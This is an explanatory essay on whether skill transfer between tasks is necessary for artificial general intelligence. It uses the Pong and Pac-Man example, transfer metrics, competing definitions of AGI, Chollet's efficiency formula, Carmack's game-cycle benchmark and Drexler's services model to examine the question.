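# Is skill transfer between tasks a necessary step toward artificial general intelligence?

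## What skill transfer is, and what the Pong and Pac-Man example claims

Skill transfer occurs when learning one task changes how fast or how well a learner masters another. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century, and AI researchers study it in programs that learn. It matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do or learn roughly the full range of what people can, because a learner that started every task from scratch would seem unlikely to cover that range. Some researchers therefore consider transfer a necessary step toward AGI. Others think that broad training makes a separate step unnecessary, or that the usual tests prove little.

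The usual illustration uses two arcade games. A program trains until it beats good human players at Pong, where each player slides a paddle up and down to hit a ball past the other. Its programmers then switch it to Pac-Man, where the player steers through a maze eating dots and dodging ghosts, and it does no better than a program that has never played anything. It seems that a person who had played Pong for as many hours would come to Pac-Man already understanding controls, points and opponents. So the program lacks something that general intelligence needs.

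The Pong and Pac-Man example makes a claim about a program and a claim about people, and draws an inference from the difference. The claim about the program goes back at least to the publicity around the deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, published in February 2015. DQN learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600 console. Gibney (2015), in *Game-playing software holds lessons for neuroscience*, wrote that a DQN that masters one game is "no better at tackling the next". According to Jacobson (2015), in *Artificial intelligence program teaches itself to play Atari games*, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis said much the same to reporters that week, and added that even toddlers can carry learning from one situation to another. New Scientist made the point with Pong and Breakout in October 2016. It is unclear who first paired Pong with Pac-Man.

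DQN did badly at Ms. Pac-Man, the Pac-Man game in its set of 49, even when it trained on that game directly. Jacobson reported that Vlad Mnih, one of DQN's designers, attributed this to the planning and foresight the game requires. So if an agent that learned Pong first plays Ms. Pac-Man poorly, the cause could be the game's difficulty and the method's limits rather than a failure of transfer. A fair comparison would be between that agent and one of the same design that trained only on Ms. Pac-Man.

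### How an agent learns Pong

DQN combines deep learning with reinforcement learning. Deep learning adjusts the connection strengths (weights) in a network with many layers of simulated neurons. Reinforcement learning improves behavior by trial and error from a reward signal, without anyone supplying the correct move. Researchers first got the combination to work on Atari games in 2013. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that until then, most researchers thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games.

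The agent receives the score and the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, so the screens give it 28,224 numbers at any moment. It gets four screens because a single one doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Nobody tells it the rules or that there is a ball. The network uses the numbers to compute one output for each joystick action, an estimate of the points the agent will collect from now on if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. The usual symbol for this estimate is Q(s, a), the value of action *a* in situation *s*.

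At the start the weights are random, the estimates are noise, and the paddle twitches about. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, since otherwise it would never find out what the alternatives lead to. In Pong it earns +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when the ball gets past its own paddle, and 0 the rest of the time. The training program then compares each estimate with a slightly better informed one:

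target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in *s′*, and γ is a discount a little below 1. The program makes millions of small adjustments to the weights, each meant to move Q(s, a) toward the target.

When the ball gets past the paddle, the reward is −1, and the estimate for the situation just before the miss drops toward −1. When a similar rally recurs, the estimate for the situation one step earlier drops too, because its target includes the value of the situation that follows. Over many rallies, the effect of the loss reaches a moment when the paddle could still have hit the ball, and the estimates for "up" and "down" at that moment begin to differ. From then on, choosing the action with the highest estimate moves the paddle to meet the ball. If γ is 0.99, a point sixty decisions away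 still counts for about 0.55 of its value (0.99 to the sixtieth power), which is enough for Pong. This helps much less in a maze, where the consequences of a turn may lie far ahead.

Training took about two weeks per game on one desktop computer with a graphics processor, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Google AI Learns Classic Arcade Games From Scratch*. Google's *From Pixels to Actions* (2015) compared games with different scoring systems by using a scale on which random play rates 0 and a professional human tester rates 100. If random play earns 100 points in a game and the tester earns 500, an agent that earns 400 rates 75. DQN rated above 75 on 29 of the 49 games.

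### What the weights hold, and why Pac-Man defeats them

After training, the network's weights define a function from Pong screens to the values of Pong actions. A pattern of pixels mattered in training only to the extent that it helped predict Pong points. Training never rewarded the network for having a concept of a ball or a game.

Such a function can depend heavily on the details of its game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse and Blüml (2025) tested trained agents on a version of Pong with an enemy paddle that was easier to beat, and the agents failed to catch the ball. The change should not have affected an agent that had learned to go where the ball is heading. The agents' moves most likely depended on regularities of the original game, perhaps including how the enemy paddle normally moves. A skill that fails against a weaker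 opponent probably won't help much in Pac-Man's maze.

If a network trained on Pong is given Pac-Man screens, the layers that respond to a small bright square crossing an empty field receive walls, dots and ghosts instead. Its outputs don't match either, because a paddle needs two directions and a maze needs four. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) discusses this mismatch in general terms. An agent that moves between tasks with different actions needs a mapping from the old actions to the new ones. Identical labels don't remove this need, because the same label can refer to different effects, as when "forward" takes a car the opposite way after it has been turned around. Even with a perfect mapping, the Pong network would still estimate rallies won and assign no value to a dot.

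That experiment tests zero-shot transfer, performing the new task with no practice on it, which is demanding. A less demanding experiment starts with the Pong weights and then trains on Pac-Man in the ordinary way. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a standard method, in which the values from the first task initialize the values for the second. Every weight can change during the new training. The old weights help if they contain something also useful in Pac-Man, such as a way of picking out moving objects (positive transfer), and they do harm if the agent has to unlearn them first (negative transfer).

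The 2015 remarks were not based on either experiment. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights, so nothing learned in one game could help with the next. The general part of DQN was its learning procedure. The same is true of DeepMind's later Agent57, which learned all 57 games in a standard Atari collection with one algorithm, as MIT Technology Review reported, but trained anew on each. The Pong and Pac-Man example is about a player that gets better at learning games, which is a different achievement from a learning procedure that works on 57 games.

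### Measuring transfer

To measure transfer, researchers plot two learning curves for the new task, one for an agent with earlier training and one for an agent that trains from scratch, and compare them. Taylor and Stone list five measures, of which three do most of the work:

- The head start ("jumpstart") is the difference in score before any practice on the new task.
- The time to a set score ("time to threshold") is how much practice each agent needs to reach a level that the experimenter chose in advance.
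- The final score ("asymptotic performance") is where each agent ends up when more practice stops helping.

Each measure has a weakness. A head start doesn't measure later learning. The final score may take a very long time to settle, and two agents can reach the same one after very different amounts of practice. The time to reach a set score depends on the score chosen. The measures can also give conflicting results for the same agent, which might start no better than a novice, reach a decent score sooner, and then level off below the novice's eventual best. Taylor and Stone recommend reporting several measures.

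The most natural single measure for the Pong and Pac-Man claim is the amount of practice needed with earlier training divided by the amount needed without it. Suppose an agent that starts from scratch needs 10 million screens of Pac-Man to reach 1,000 points, and a second agent that starts with weights trained on Pong needs 8 million. The ratio is 8/10 = 0.8, so training on Pong reduced the Pac-Man practice needed by a fifth. If the second agent had needed 12 million screens, the ratio would be 1.2 and the transfer would be negative. The popular claim is that the ratio is close to 1, meaning that training on Pong makes little difference.

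But if learning Pong took 5 million screens, the second agent has used 13 million in all, and the ratio becomes 1.3. Narvekar and colleagues call it weak transfer when the experimenter ignores the time spent on the first task, and strong transfer when the experimenter counts it. Counting it makes sense if the goal is to train a Pac-Man player with as few screens as possible. Only weak transfer is workable for the comparison with people, because nobody counts the years of childhood in which a person learned what "left of" means. The program has learned only Pong before it starts Pac-Man, while the person also has a lifetime of other experience, so a person's quick start at Pac-Man does not show how much of it came from Pong.

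Dividing the machine's transfer ratio by a human's would not solve this problem. Taylor and Stone point out that people who are already good at the new task gain little from earlier practice, so an unskilled machine that gains a lot could appear to be better at transfer.

In the literature, "transfer ratio" usually means something other than the ratio of learning times. Taylor and Stone's formula takes the total reward with transfer, subtracts the total without it, and divides by the total without it, so totals of 1,000 with transfer and 500 without give 1.0. A later survey, *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), divides one final score by the other. *Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) divides the total reward with transfer by the total without it, so a higher ratio is better. A lower ratio is better when comparing learning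 times, and the training times in that experiment give ratios from about 0.7 to 2.0, depending on the set-up.

### What transfer is not

Three other abilities often get mixed up with transfer, and an agent can have any of them without it.

In multi-task learning, one system trains on many tasks together. The fact that a single network can play 57 games is not, on its own, evidence that it would learn a 58th any faster. The tasks also tend to be similar, as in Taylor and Stone's example of a series of hill-climbing problems that differ only in how slippery the hill is. Transfer research, by contrast, allows any pair of tasks.

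Continual learning means learning tasks one after another while keeping earlier skills. Its characteristic failure is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill when it trains on a new one. *L2Explorer* (2022), a test environment for agents that keep learning, has separate scores for forward transfer (the effect of old learning on a new task), backward transfer (the effect of new learning on an old task) and forgetting. Separate scores are useful because an agent can do well on one and badly on another. For example, an agent might win at Pong by 18 points, learn Pac-Man in half the usual time, then return to Pong and lose by 20. It would have shown excellent forward transfer but lost its skill at Pong.

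Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level. Transfer can improve it, but so can good built-in assumptions or a better learning rule. An agent that mastered each Atari game in an hour, starting from random weights each time, would be very sample-efficient but show no transfer. If learning Pong cut an agent's practice on another game from 10 million screens to 5 million, that would be strong transfer, but the agent would still need far more practice than the few minutes a person needs. *L2Explorer* scores sample efficiency separately from transfer. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025) defines forward transfer as a gain over an agent with no prior experience, so a fast learner gets no credit for speed it would have had anyway.

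### Three definitions of AGI

Whether AGI needs transfer depends on what counts as AGI, and current definitions differ in kind. ARC Prize runs puzzle and game tests that grew out of François Chollet's theory of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems by adapting psychologists' tests for ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57 percent overall and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new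 information.

| Definition | What it measures | Could a system meet it without transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | How many skills a system can learn, and how efficiently | Hardly, unless its designers built in what people get from earlier learning |
| OpenAI | Performance at paid work | In principle yes, with separate training for each job |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A profile of ten cognitive abilities | On paper yes: no component scores the effect of one task on learning another |

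The same machine can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition it considered, the claim held only under the one based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on psychological profile or skill acquisition, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without data on machines replacing labor. The scoring was one author's own, but the same kind of disagreement has since occurred in public. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally AGI had arrived, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI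 Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). ARC Prize found that the same model scored up to 99.9 percent on unfamiliar games without instructions, but declined to call it AGI because it considered such games far tidier than the real world.

### Four meanings of "necessary"

People who call skill transfer a necessary step toward AGI may mean any of four things, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

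They may mean that transfer is necessary *by definition*. IEEE's page *Artificial general intelligence* describes the goal as a machine whose competence transfers across arbitrary tasks and domains. Under that definition, a machine without transfer would not count as AGI, so no experiment could show AGI arriving without it. ARC Prize's definition comes close to requiring transfer, because a machine would have to keep up with human learners, whose skills build on one another. A student can learn calculus in a year because they already know algebra, and a machine that started without algebra would have to learn both in that year. The only exception would be a machine with algebra built in. OpenAI's definition does not make transfer necessary, and neither does that of Hendrycks and colleagues, although the latter includes a test of reasoning about novel problems, which is at least related to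 transfer.

They may mean that transfer is *required in practice*, so that AGI without it is conceivable but would take too many resources to build. Taylor and Stone give the basic reason, that learning hard tasks from scratch is "often slow or infeasible". The answer can therefore change with more data, more computing power or better methods. This claim is most interesting under OpenAI's definition, where separate training for every occupation is conceivable, but it is unclear whether anyone could complete it while the occupations keep changing. Under IEEE's definition, the need for transfer follows automatically, whatever resources learning without it would take.

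They may mean an *earlier stage that must come first*. In *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019), Shevlin, Vold and colleagues described a contest in which agents explore a simulated playground and then face problems, borrowed from research on animals, that they have never practiced. The paper called success there "an important first step" toward general intelligence of the biological kind, with a long way still to go. If transfer is part of what AGI means, AGI must include it, but transfer could still be the last part to develop. Someone who says that it must come first therefore needs a further argument about the order in which abilities develop.

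Or they may mean that transfer is a *reliable sign of distance*, so that a system that cannot transfer skills is far from AGI, and better transfer means that AGI is nearer. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* connects failure at unfamiliar games with AGI in this way. If a definition of AGI includes transfer, a system without it is by definition not AGI, but could still be any distance from it. Adding the missing ability may take a month or fifty years. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues suits this reading best because it includes a measure of distance, and one could check whether systems with higher scores also transfer more.

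The Pong and Pac-Man example is much more relevant to some of these readings than to others. It has no bearing on the claim that transfer is necessary by definition, since that claim doesn't depend on experiments. For the practical reading, it provides one instance of a method that must learn every new game from scratch, but leaves open whether other methods must do the same. It provides no evidence about the order of stages, because it describes one agent at one moment. People mostly cite the example as a sign of how far AI is from general intelligence, but a single pair of games is a very small sample for judging that.

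## The view that general intelligence requires skill transfer

People who think AGI requires skill transfer seldom rest their case on Pong and Pac-Man alone. Researchers and programmers have offered several arguments since 2008, which fit together roughly as follows:

1. A machine in the real world gets too little experience of each task to learn it from scratch.
2. People cope with new tasks by carrying over concepts that they have separated from the setting where they learned them.
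3. Intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skill, so a large stock of skills is no proof of intelligence.
4. An agent that has spent weeks mastering dozens of games should stop learning each new one like a novice, and agents don't stop.
5. The world changes, so a system with fixed skills will fail at things it used to do well.
6. Therefore a generally intelligent machine must be able to use what it has already learned when it meets something new.

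Few of the people who proposed these premises would defend all of them, and the meaning of "must" in the conclusion depends on which premise supports it.

### Too little experience

Taylor, Kuhlmann and Stone (2008), in *Transfer Learning and Intelligence*, argued that a generally intelligent agent has to learn because no designer can foresee every situation. Reinforcement learning suits such an agent because it needs only a reward signal, but the algorithms of the time often needed millions of training examples. An agent that takes months or years to master fairly simple tasks can hardly count as generally intelligent. To learn quickly enough, they argued, an agent has to draw on related tasks it has learned before.

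Their example is a household transport assistant that fetches groceries, drives the children to school and collects the parents from work. All three errands involve handling a vehicle, obeying traffic laws, scheduling and navigating. If the family then asks the assistant to take the laundry to the cleaner, they will expect it to manage almost immediately. An assistant that had to relearn driving for that errand would be useless, even if it eventually drove well.

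This argument supports the practical reading of "necessary". If gaining experience used no resources and did no harm, it would be acceptable for the assistant to learn the laundry run from scratch.

Taylor and colleagues used a game called Mummy Maze to show that transfer can reduce the experience an agent needs. An explorer tries to reach the exit before a mummy catches him. The mummy takes two steps for each of his but follows a fixed rule, so the explorer can lure it into a dead end. The agent first practiced on 20 random mazes in which it knew everything and could calculate the best play. From these it learned a rule of thumb for judging which tend to end in escape, based on the walls around the mummy and the direction of the explorer. In the test mazes, the mummy followed a different rule. The agent knew neither that rule nor the walls, and had to query a game server for every move it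 considered. The practice still reduced the number of queries it needed by 27 percent.

When practice time is included, transfer reduced the total only for the largest mazes, and only with 10 practice mazes instead of 20 (from 563 seconds to 461). The researchers estimated that an average small maze took 178 seconds without transfer and 502 with it, including 372 seconds of practice. But these totals count all the practice against a single maze. Each small maze took about 48 seconds less after practice, so by the eighth the agent would have saved more time than it spent practicing. The household assistant, with years of errands ahead of it, would also have many tasks over which to make up its practice time.

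One objection is that a shortage of experience creates a need for fast learning, and transfer is only one way to learn fast. If a designer built in a driving program, the assistant would pick up the laundry run quickly without transferring anything. It could also practice in simulation, which is close to what the Mummy Maze agent did when it replaced slow queries with fast calculation. Taylor and colleagues can reply that designers cannot build in what they did not foresee. That seems right for a machine that must handle whatever comes up, but much less so for one with a known list of jobs.

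### Concepts without their setting

The researchers decided for the Mummy Maze agent that the walls near the mummy matter, and the description they chose by hand left out where the exit was. During practice, the exit had always been in the same place. When the start and the exit could be anywhere, the saving in queries shrank from 27 percent to 8 percent. The researchers suspected that the agent had picked up a bias toward the southwest corner, so they confined the exits to that quarter of the board, and the saving rose to 30 percent. The agent had learned something about escaping mummies in general, but part of what it had learned was specific to that corner.

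In a recorded talk, Demis Hassabis called transfer "the key to actually general intelligence" and illustrated it with board games. He said he had played so many that he could immediately apply heuristics from them to a game he had never seen. No machine could do that at the time of the talk. He thought the solution lay in conceptual knowledge, meaning knowledge "abstracted away from the perceptual details of where you learned it".

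A chess player learns that it helps to leave the opponent few good moves. That idea doesn't depend on bishops or black and white squares, so the player can try it in a game with stones on a hexagonal board. A network trained on Pong has no such transferable idea, because its weights tie the value of each action to patterns of Pong pixels.

Calling transfer "key" could mean that general intelligence is, by definition, the ability to carry knowledge across domains. Hassabis also called the problem one of the big challenges on the way to general AI, which is closer to the practical claim that builders need to solve it. The board-game example gives some support to the practical claim, because it shows that humans use transfer to play new games well, but it doesn't support the definition. It also leaves open whether a machine could play new games well without transfer.

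The example also assumes that people transfer well, which some psychologists dispute. Detterman (1993) argued that people do not regularly transfer what they learn, and Taylor and colleagues themselves noted that people often miss analogies between very dissimilar tasks unless someone prompts them. Board games are a favorable case, known as near transfer, because most of them have turns, pieces, legal moves and a way to win. Even so, a heuristic learned in one board game can fail in another. Having more pieces than the opponent is good in checkers, but a beginner who follows that rule early in Othello, flipping as many discs as possible, usually loses to someone who keeps fewer discs and more available moves.

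In a later interview with CMSWire, Hassabis used a broader criterion. He called learning "synonymous with intelligence" and said the general part was whether a system could learn across any domain. A machine could meet this criterion without transfer if it had time to learn every domain from scratch.

### Efficiency as the definition of intelligence

François Chollet's argument does not depend on how people happen to learn. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the basis of ARC Prize's definition of AGI, turns efficiency in acquiring skill into a formula. With the notation simplified, it is

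intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ p × GD / (P + E) ]

The sum Σ runs over the possible courses of training for a task. The terms mean the following:

- The tasks make up the *scope*. Intelligence is always relative to one, so a system can be intelligent over board games and hopeless over household errands.
- *w* is the weight that the evaluator gives to a task, and *θ* is the score that counts as having the skill.
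- *p* is the probability of a particular course of training. Only courses that bring the system up to *θ* contribute, so a system that succeeds only with lucky training does worse.
- *GD*, generalization difficulty, is how far the skill goes beyond what the training showed. It is 0 if the shortest program that fits the training best also solves the task, and close to 1 if that program hardly helps.
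- *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already had before training began.
- *E* is experience, the new and relevant information that the system receives in training. Being told again what it already knows adds nothing.

Suppose two systems reach the same score on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2, so its ratio of difficulty to priors plus experience is 0.6/0.3 = 2. The second needs experience of 0.8, so its ratio is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. By this measure, the first system is three times as intelligent, even though both are equally skilled at the task.

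The formula also explains why ARC Prize holds that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited priors or training data. A programmer who writes good chess strategy into a machine raises *P*, which lowers the ratio. A developer who trains it on every position that will occur in the test reduces both *GD* and the ratio to 0. The machine may play superbly in both cases, but it doesn't have to cope with the unforeseen itself, either because the programmer has already done so or because nothing unforeseen occurs. For the same reason, ARC Prize regards automating most economically valuable work as a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence.

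Chollet's premise therefore makes efficient generalization necessary by definition, rather than transfer itself. His formula gives credit for going beyond the training data, which is closely related to transfer, and for learning a lot from little information. But if an agent learns Pong before Pac-Man, anything it kept from Pong that forms part of a Pac-Man solution counts as a prior. If it then learns Pac-Man from a short practice run, it scores lower than a blank agent that learned equally well from the same run. Pong would help its score only by making it a better learner. The looser requirement that AGI match human efficiency includes no such deduction for earlier learning.

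*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue in which one speaker doubts that "the sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, though he accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of it. The doubt is reasonable. An old physician may be slow to learn new software yet make diagnoses that nobody else in the hospital can, and few people would say she was intelligent only when she was younger. If efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence among several, a machine might be weak in it and still qualify as AGI because of the others.

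Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Tests that are hard to prepare for, such as ARC-AGI-3 with its unfamiliar games, serve as substitutes.

### Dozens of games and still a novice

John Carmack, the programmer behind the games *Doom* and *Quake*, founded Keen Technologies to work on AGI. He argued from his experience with game-playing agents at Upper Bound 2025, a conference in Edmonton. Its organizer, Amii, published the session as *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025). Carmack's *UpperBound 25 talk notes* include a common complaint about how slowly Atari agents learn. The standard training run is 200 million frames, or more than a month of nonstop play at 60 frames a second, while a graduate student can do as well after about an hour.

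Carmack does not think this comparison is the damaging one. He likens an agent that starts with random weights to a baby opening its eyes for the first time, and a baby that learned a video game in a month would be rather impressive. That excuse no longer applies once the agent has spent weeks mastering dozens of games, yet he says even a state-of-the-art agent "plays like an idiot" when learning a new one. He adds that the winners of a contest built around the game *Sonic* learned from scratch, and that DeepMind's multi-game agent Gato had more trouble learning a new game after learning others.

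According to Carmack, an agent that masters a game and then trains on other tasks for millions of steps plays almost randomly when it returns to that game, though it relearns the game faster than it first learned it. Each weight update for one game slightly changes the network's output for all the others, and over billions of steps even small random changes destroy a skill.

Carmack therefore proposed a benchmark in which an agent cycles through a set of games and only its scores in the last cycle count. Suppose there are eight games, the agent plays each for a day, and it goes through the cycle five times. An agent that starts from scratch every day will do no better in the fifth cycle than in the first, while one that keeps its old skills, or uses one game to learn another, should do better each cycle. It can even learn slowly at first if that helps it score higher later. Carmack would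 give the agent the full set of joystick actions, including those a game ignores, and the console would sometimes repeat the previous action so that memorizing a sequence of moves would not work. He also rejects telling the agent which game it is playing, since he sees no difference in principle between switching games and reaching a new level.

Carmack's minimum standard is to beat BBF, an agent that learns an Atari game from scratch in about two hours of play. BBF also provides the most direct objection to his argument. If learning from scratch keeps getting faster, an agent may play very badly for the first hour of every new game and very well after that. A bad first hour hardly matters in Atari, but it would matter for a machine that drives or performs surgery, where early mistakes could injure people. Carmack's complaint has more force in those cases than in the games he tested.

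The benchmark would also test memory and skill transfer together. An agent that remembered all eight games perfectly but could not use one to learn another would do very well in the fifth round. Adding an unfamiliar ninth game at the end would separate the two abilities.

Carmack treats failure at new games mainly as a sign that AGI is still far off. He suggests that anyone who thinks AGI in a robot body is near should ask a dancing humanoid robot to pick up a joystick and learn an obscure video game. His team built a simpler device to play video games, with a camera facing the screen and motors on a real joystick, and tested it on eight games, including Ms. Pac-Man. He was less sure about language models. He wondered whether one could learn to perform well in an environment that was not in its training data, and thought success would be important even if the learning were grotesquely inefficient.

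### Fixed skills in a changing world

Another argument is that having a skill includes being able to adapt when circumstances change. A professional player of *StarCraft II*, a strategy game about building and commanding armies, may lose a few games to a strategy nobody has used before, but she will then work out an answer. In 2025 a skeptic of near-term AGI argued on these grounds that a collection of frozen skills is not general intelligence. In the skeptic's view, a network whose weights stop changing after training can't adapt this way, and even if it kept learning, it would learn too slowly to keep up.

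The skeptic bases "too slowly" on an estimate for AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft II* program, which ranked above 99.8 percent of active players according to DeepMind (2019). He put its practice against itself at 60,000 years. For comparison he assumed, in the machine's favor, that a human professional reaches that level only at 35, after playing 16 hours a day since birth. That is about 23 years of continuous play, so by this estimate AlphaStar practiced more than 2,500 times as long as the human.

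The 60,000 years are probably the combined total for a group of agents rather than one player's experience. bit-tech quoted DeepMind as saying that each agent in the first version, shown in January 2019, experienced up to 200 years of play. The later version trained for 44 days. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* gives 16,000 simultaneous matches for each agent in training, according to a passage the writer gwern quoted in an online discussion. At normal speed, that comes to about 1,900 years per agent, or 23,000 for the 12 agents that trained together. A total of 60,000 is therefore plausible only for the whole group, with the games running at more than twice normal speed. One agent's share would then be 5,000 years, and the ratio would drop to a little over 200. Counting the practice of all 12 agents as one player's is a bit like crediting a professional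 with the hours her opponents have played, though some of these opponents existed only to expose the main agents' weaknesses.

The human figure is deliberately wrong in the other direction. *StarCraft II* came out in 2010, so nobody had played it for even ten years when AlphaStar appeared. A professional's 20,000 hours of practice amount to about 2.3 years of play, and 5,000 divided by 2.3 is roughly 2,200. The two corrections nearly cancel out.

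But using 20,000 hours makes a third problem worse, because it compares a network that started with no knowledge to an adult who already understood walls, armies, maps and bluffing. The inflated figure of 23 years reduces this problem. At sixteen hours a day since birth, it covers about every waking hour of a life, including what a person learns in childhood. It still leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain.

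AlphaStar also had prior knowledge when it began to play itself, because it had first learned to imitate 971,000 human games, equivalent to about 18 years of play if a game lasts ten minutes. Bit-tech reported that in the January version, this first stage was enough to beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in about 95 percent of matches. Most of the practice after that went into improving from competent to nearly the best, which is slow for people too.

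Even so, AlphaStar needed far more play than a person does, on any reasonable figures. A professional may learn faster because she brings knowledge from elsewhere, which would be transfer, or because her brain learns more from each game, which would not. Either explanation is consistent with the ratio, so the estimate supports the claim that AlphaStar learned inefficiently but doesn't show whether transfer would fix this.

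A more direct objection to the argument about frozen skills is that a language model with fixed weights can still adapt to what it reads in the current session (in-context learning), and developers can retrain it when the world changes. The skeptic replies that much of the data needed for retraining doesn't exist. Therapists rarely record their sessions, for privacy reasons, business deals happen in private, and there may be no video of some obscure factory tool. If a machine needs thousands of times more examples than a person, it will never get them. This reply depends entirely on how fast the machine learns, so it supports a practical need for fast learning. The skeptic also treats fast learning as part of what general intelligence means, which would make it necessary by definition. He concluded that AGI before 2033 is very unlikely.

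The same writer cited MuZero as an example of failure to generalize because it can play 57 Atari games but could not play a 58th. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan ahead. The example is misleading because MuZero, like DQN and Agent57, is one algorithm that trained separately on each game. The largest version in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) trained on 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. The algorithm could very likely learn a 58th game with another ten years of play. MuZero is therefore a good example of slow learning, but it is not evidence that experience of many games fails to transfer, because each network trained on only one game.

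### When fast learning requires transfer

Most of these arguments establish a need to learn quickly, but their proponents tend to leave unstated the step from quick learning to transfer. A system that learns a task from very little experience must get the rest of what it needs elsewhere. Its designers may have built it in, or the system may have learned it earlier. A better learning rule gets more out of each experience but can't extract information the experience doesn't contain. For example, an hour of driving to the grocery store contains nothing about what to do when an ambulance approaches from behind, unless one appears during the drive.

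In Atari games, designers can supply the little knowledge that an agent doesn't get from experience. Most agents use networks with a built-in assumption that a pattern of pixels means much the same thing wherever it appears on the screen, and BBF needs little else besides a good learning procedure. The household assistant would need to know about traffic law, the habits of children, the layout of shops and many things its designers would never think to list. Building in all this knowledge becomes less plausible as the range of tasks widens, and it seems hopeless for the full range of what people do. If designers can't build it in, the system must have learned much of it earlier, and the practical argument for transfer succeeds.

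The assistant might gain the same knowledge from a single long course of training on varied material, completed before its first errand, rather than by mastering separate skills one after another, as in Carmack's cycle of games.

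## The view that broad training makes a separate transfer step unnecessary

If long, varied training can prepare an assistant for errands it has never run, perhaps nobody needs to treat skill transfer as a separate problem. People reach this conclusion for three reasons that do not fit together well. Suppose a family asks the assistant to take laundry to the cleaner for the first time. On the *coverage* view, the assistant can call on a laundry specialist that already exists or can be built. On the *by-product* view, it copes because learning from so much varied material also taught it to transfer skills, without separate training for that. Those who consider generality *the wrong target* would ask only how quickly it can learn the errand.

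### Covering tasks with specialists

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) presents the most developed version of the coverage view, Comprehensive AI Services, as an alternative to picturing advanced AI as a single agent. In this model, many services, such as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design, together do the work people expect from AGI. Each service has a bounded job and can call on others.

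Drexler separates learning from competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns well and an expert intelligent because of what he can do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new memories, he could still solve hard problems in his field. Software developers routinely separate the two. They can freeze a trained system and copy it, so another system can download a skill that took the first one months to learn. On this view, people depend on transfer partly because they cannot copy skills from one another.

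Drexler also thinks specialization makes learning easier. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations have little to do with one another, so different people can learn them in parallel, and a manager can coordinate the three without mastering any. He doubted that a single system generalizing over all of human knowledge made sense. He has since extended his model to large language models in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, where he still describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

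New tasks are the obvious difficulty for this view. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a floor, with similar tasks close together and each service as a tile covering some of them. Each request goes to the nearest service. If no service covers the task, another service trains a new one on demand. If that fails, an automated research system searches for new network designs, training methods and data, which is slower and more expensive. Drexler agrees that general intelligence requires "an open-ended ability to develop novel capabilities", but he places this ability in the services that build other services. Such a system has less need to transfer skills between tasks because it can build a specialist for each one.

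DQN trains a separate player for each game, which shows on a small scale how training a new system for each task can replace transfer. With enough data and computing power, a better procedure of the same kind might cover every human task without transfer. Drexler's proposal still includes some transfer. He calls the reuse of one specialist in many contexts "in itself a form of transfer learning", and he suggests looking for an existing network that nearly fits a new task and training it further. That is ordinary transfer, though it happens in the collection of services and no single agent needs to be good at it.

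*Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends coverage with a "subtraction test". Suppose people had every capability they hope to get from AGI, but in separate narrow models. Would they lose anything? The post counts transfer as one more capability on the list. But unlike translation or theorem proving, transfer reduces the training needed to add other capabilities, each of which would otherwise have to be learned from scratch.

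The post allows for this point when it compares a system that has 1,000 skills and no transfer with one that has 100 skills and can extend them to slightly unfamiliar tasks. It suggests that the second is more valuable only if the extensions can form a chain, with each newly learned task leading to another. If each skill leads to three new ones, the second system has 400 skills after one step, still far fewer than 1,000, but 4,000 after three.

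### What coverage costs

The case for coverage depends partly on price. If there are N tasks and a separate specialist for each costs C, the total is N × C. The alternative is to pay a shared cost S for broad training and then a smaller cost c to adapt the result to each task, which comes to S + N × c. Broad training is cheaper when

N > S / (C − c)

Suppose a specialist for each task costs $1 million, broad training costs $450 million, and each adaptation costs $100,000. The two approaches cost the same at 450 / 0.9 = 500 tasks. Specialists cost less for 100 tasks ($100 million versus $460 million) but more for 2,000 ($2 billion versus $650 million).

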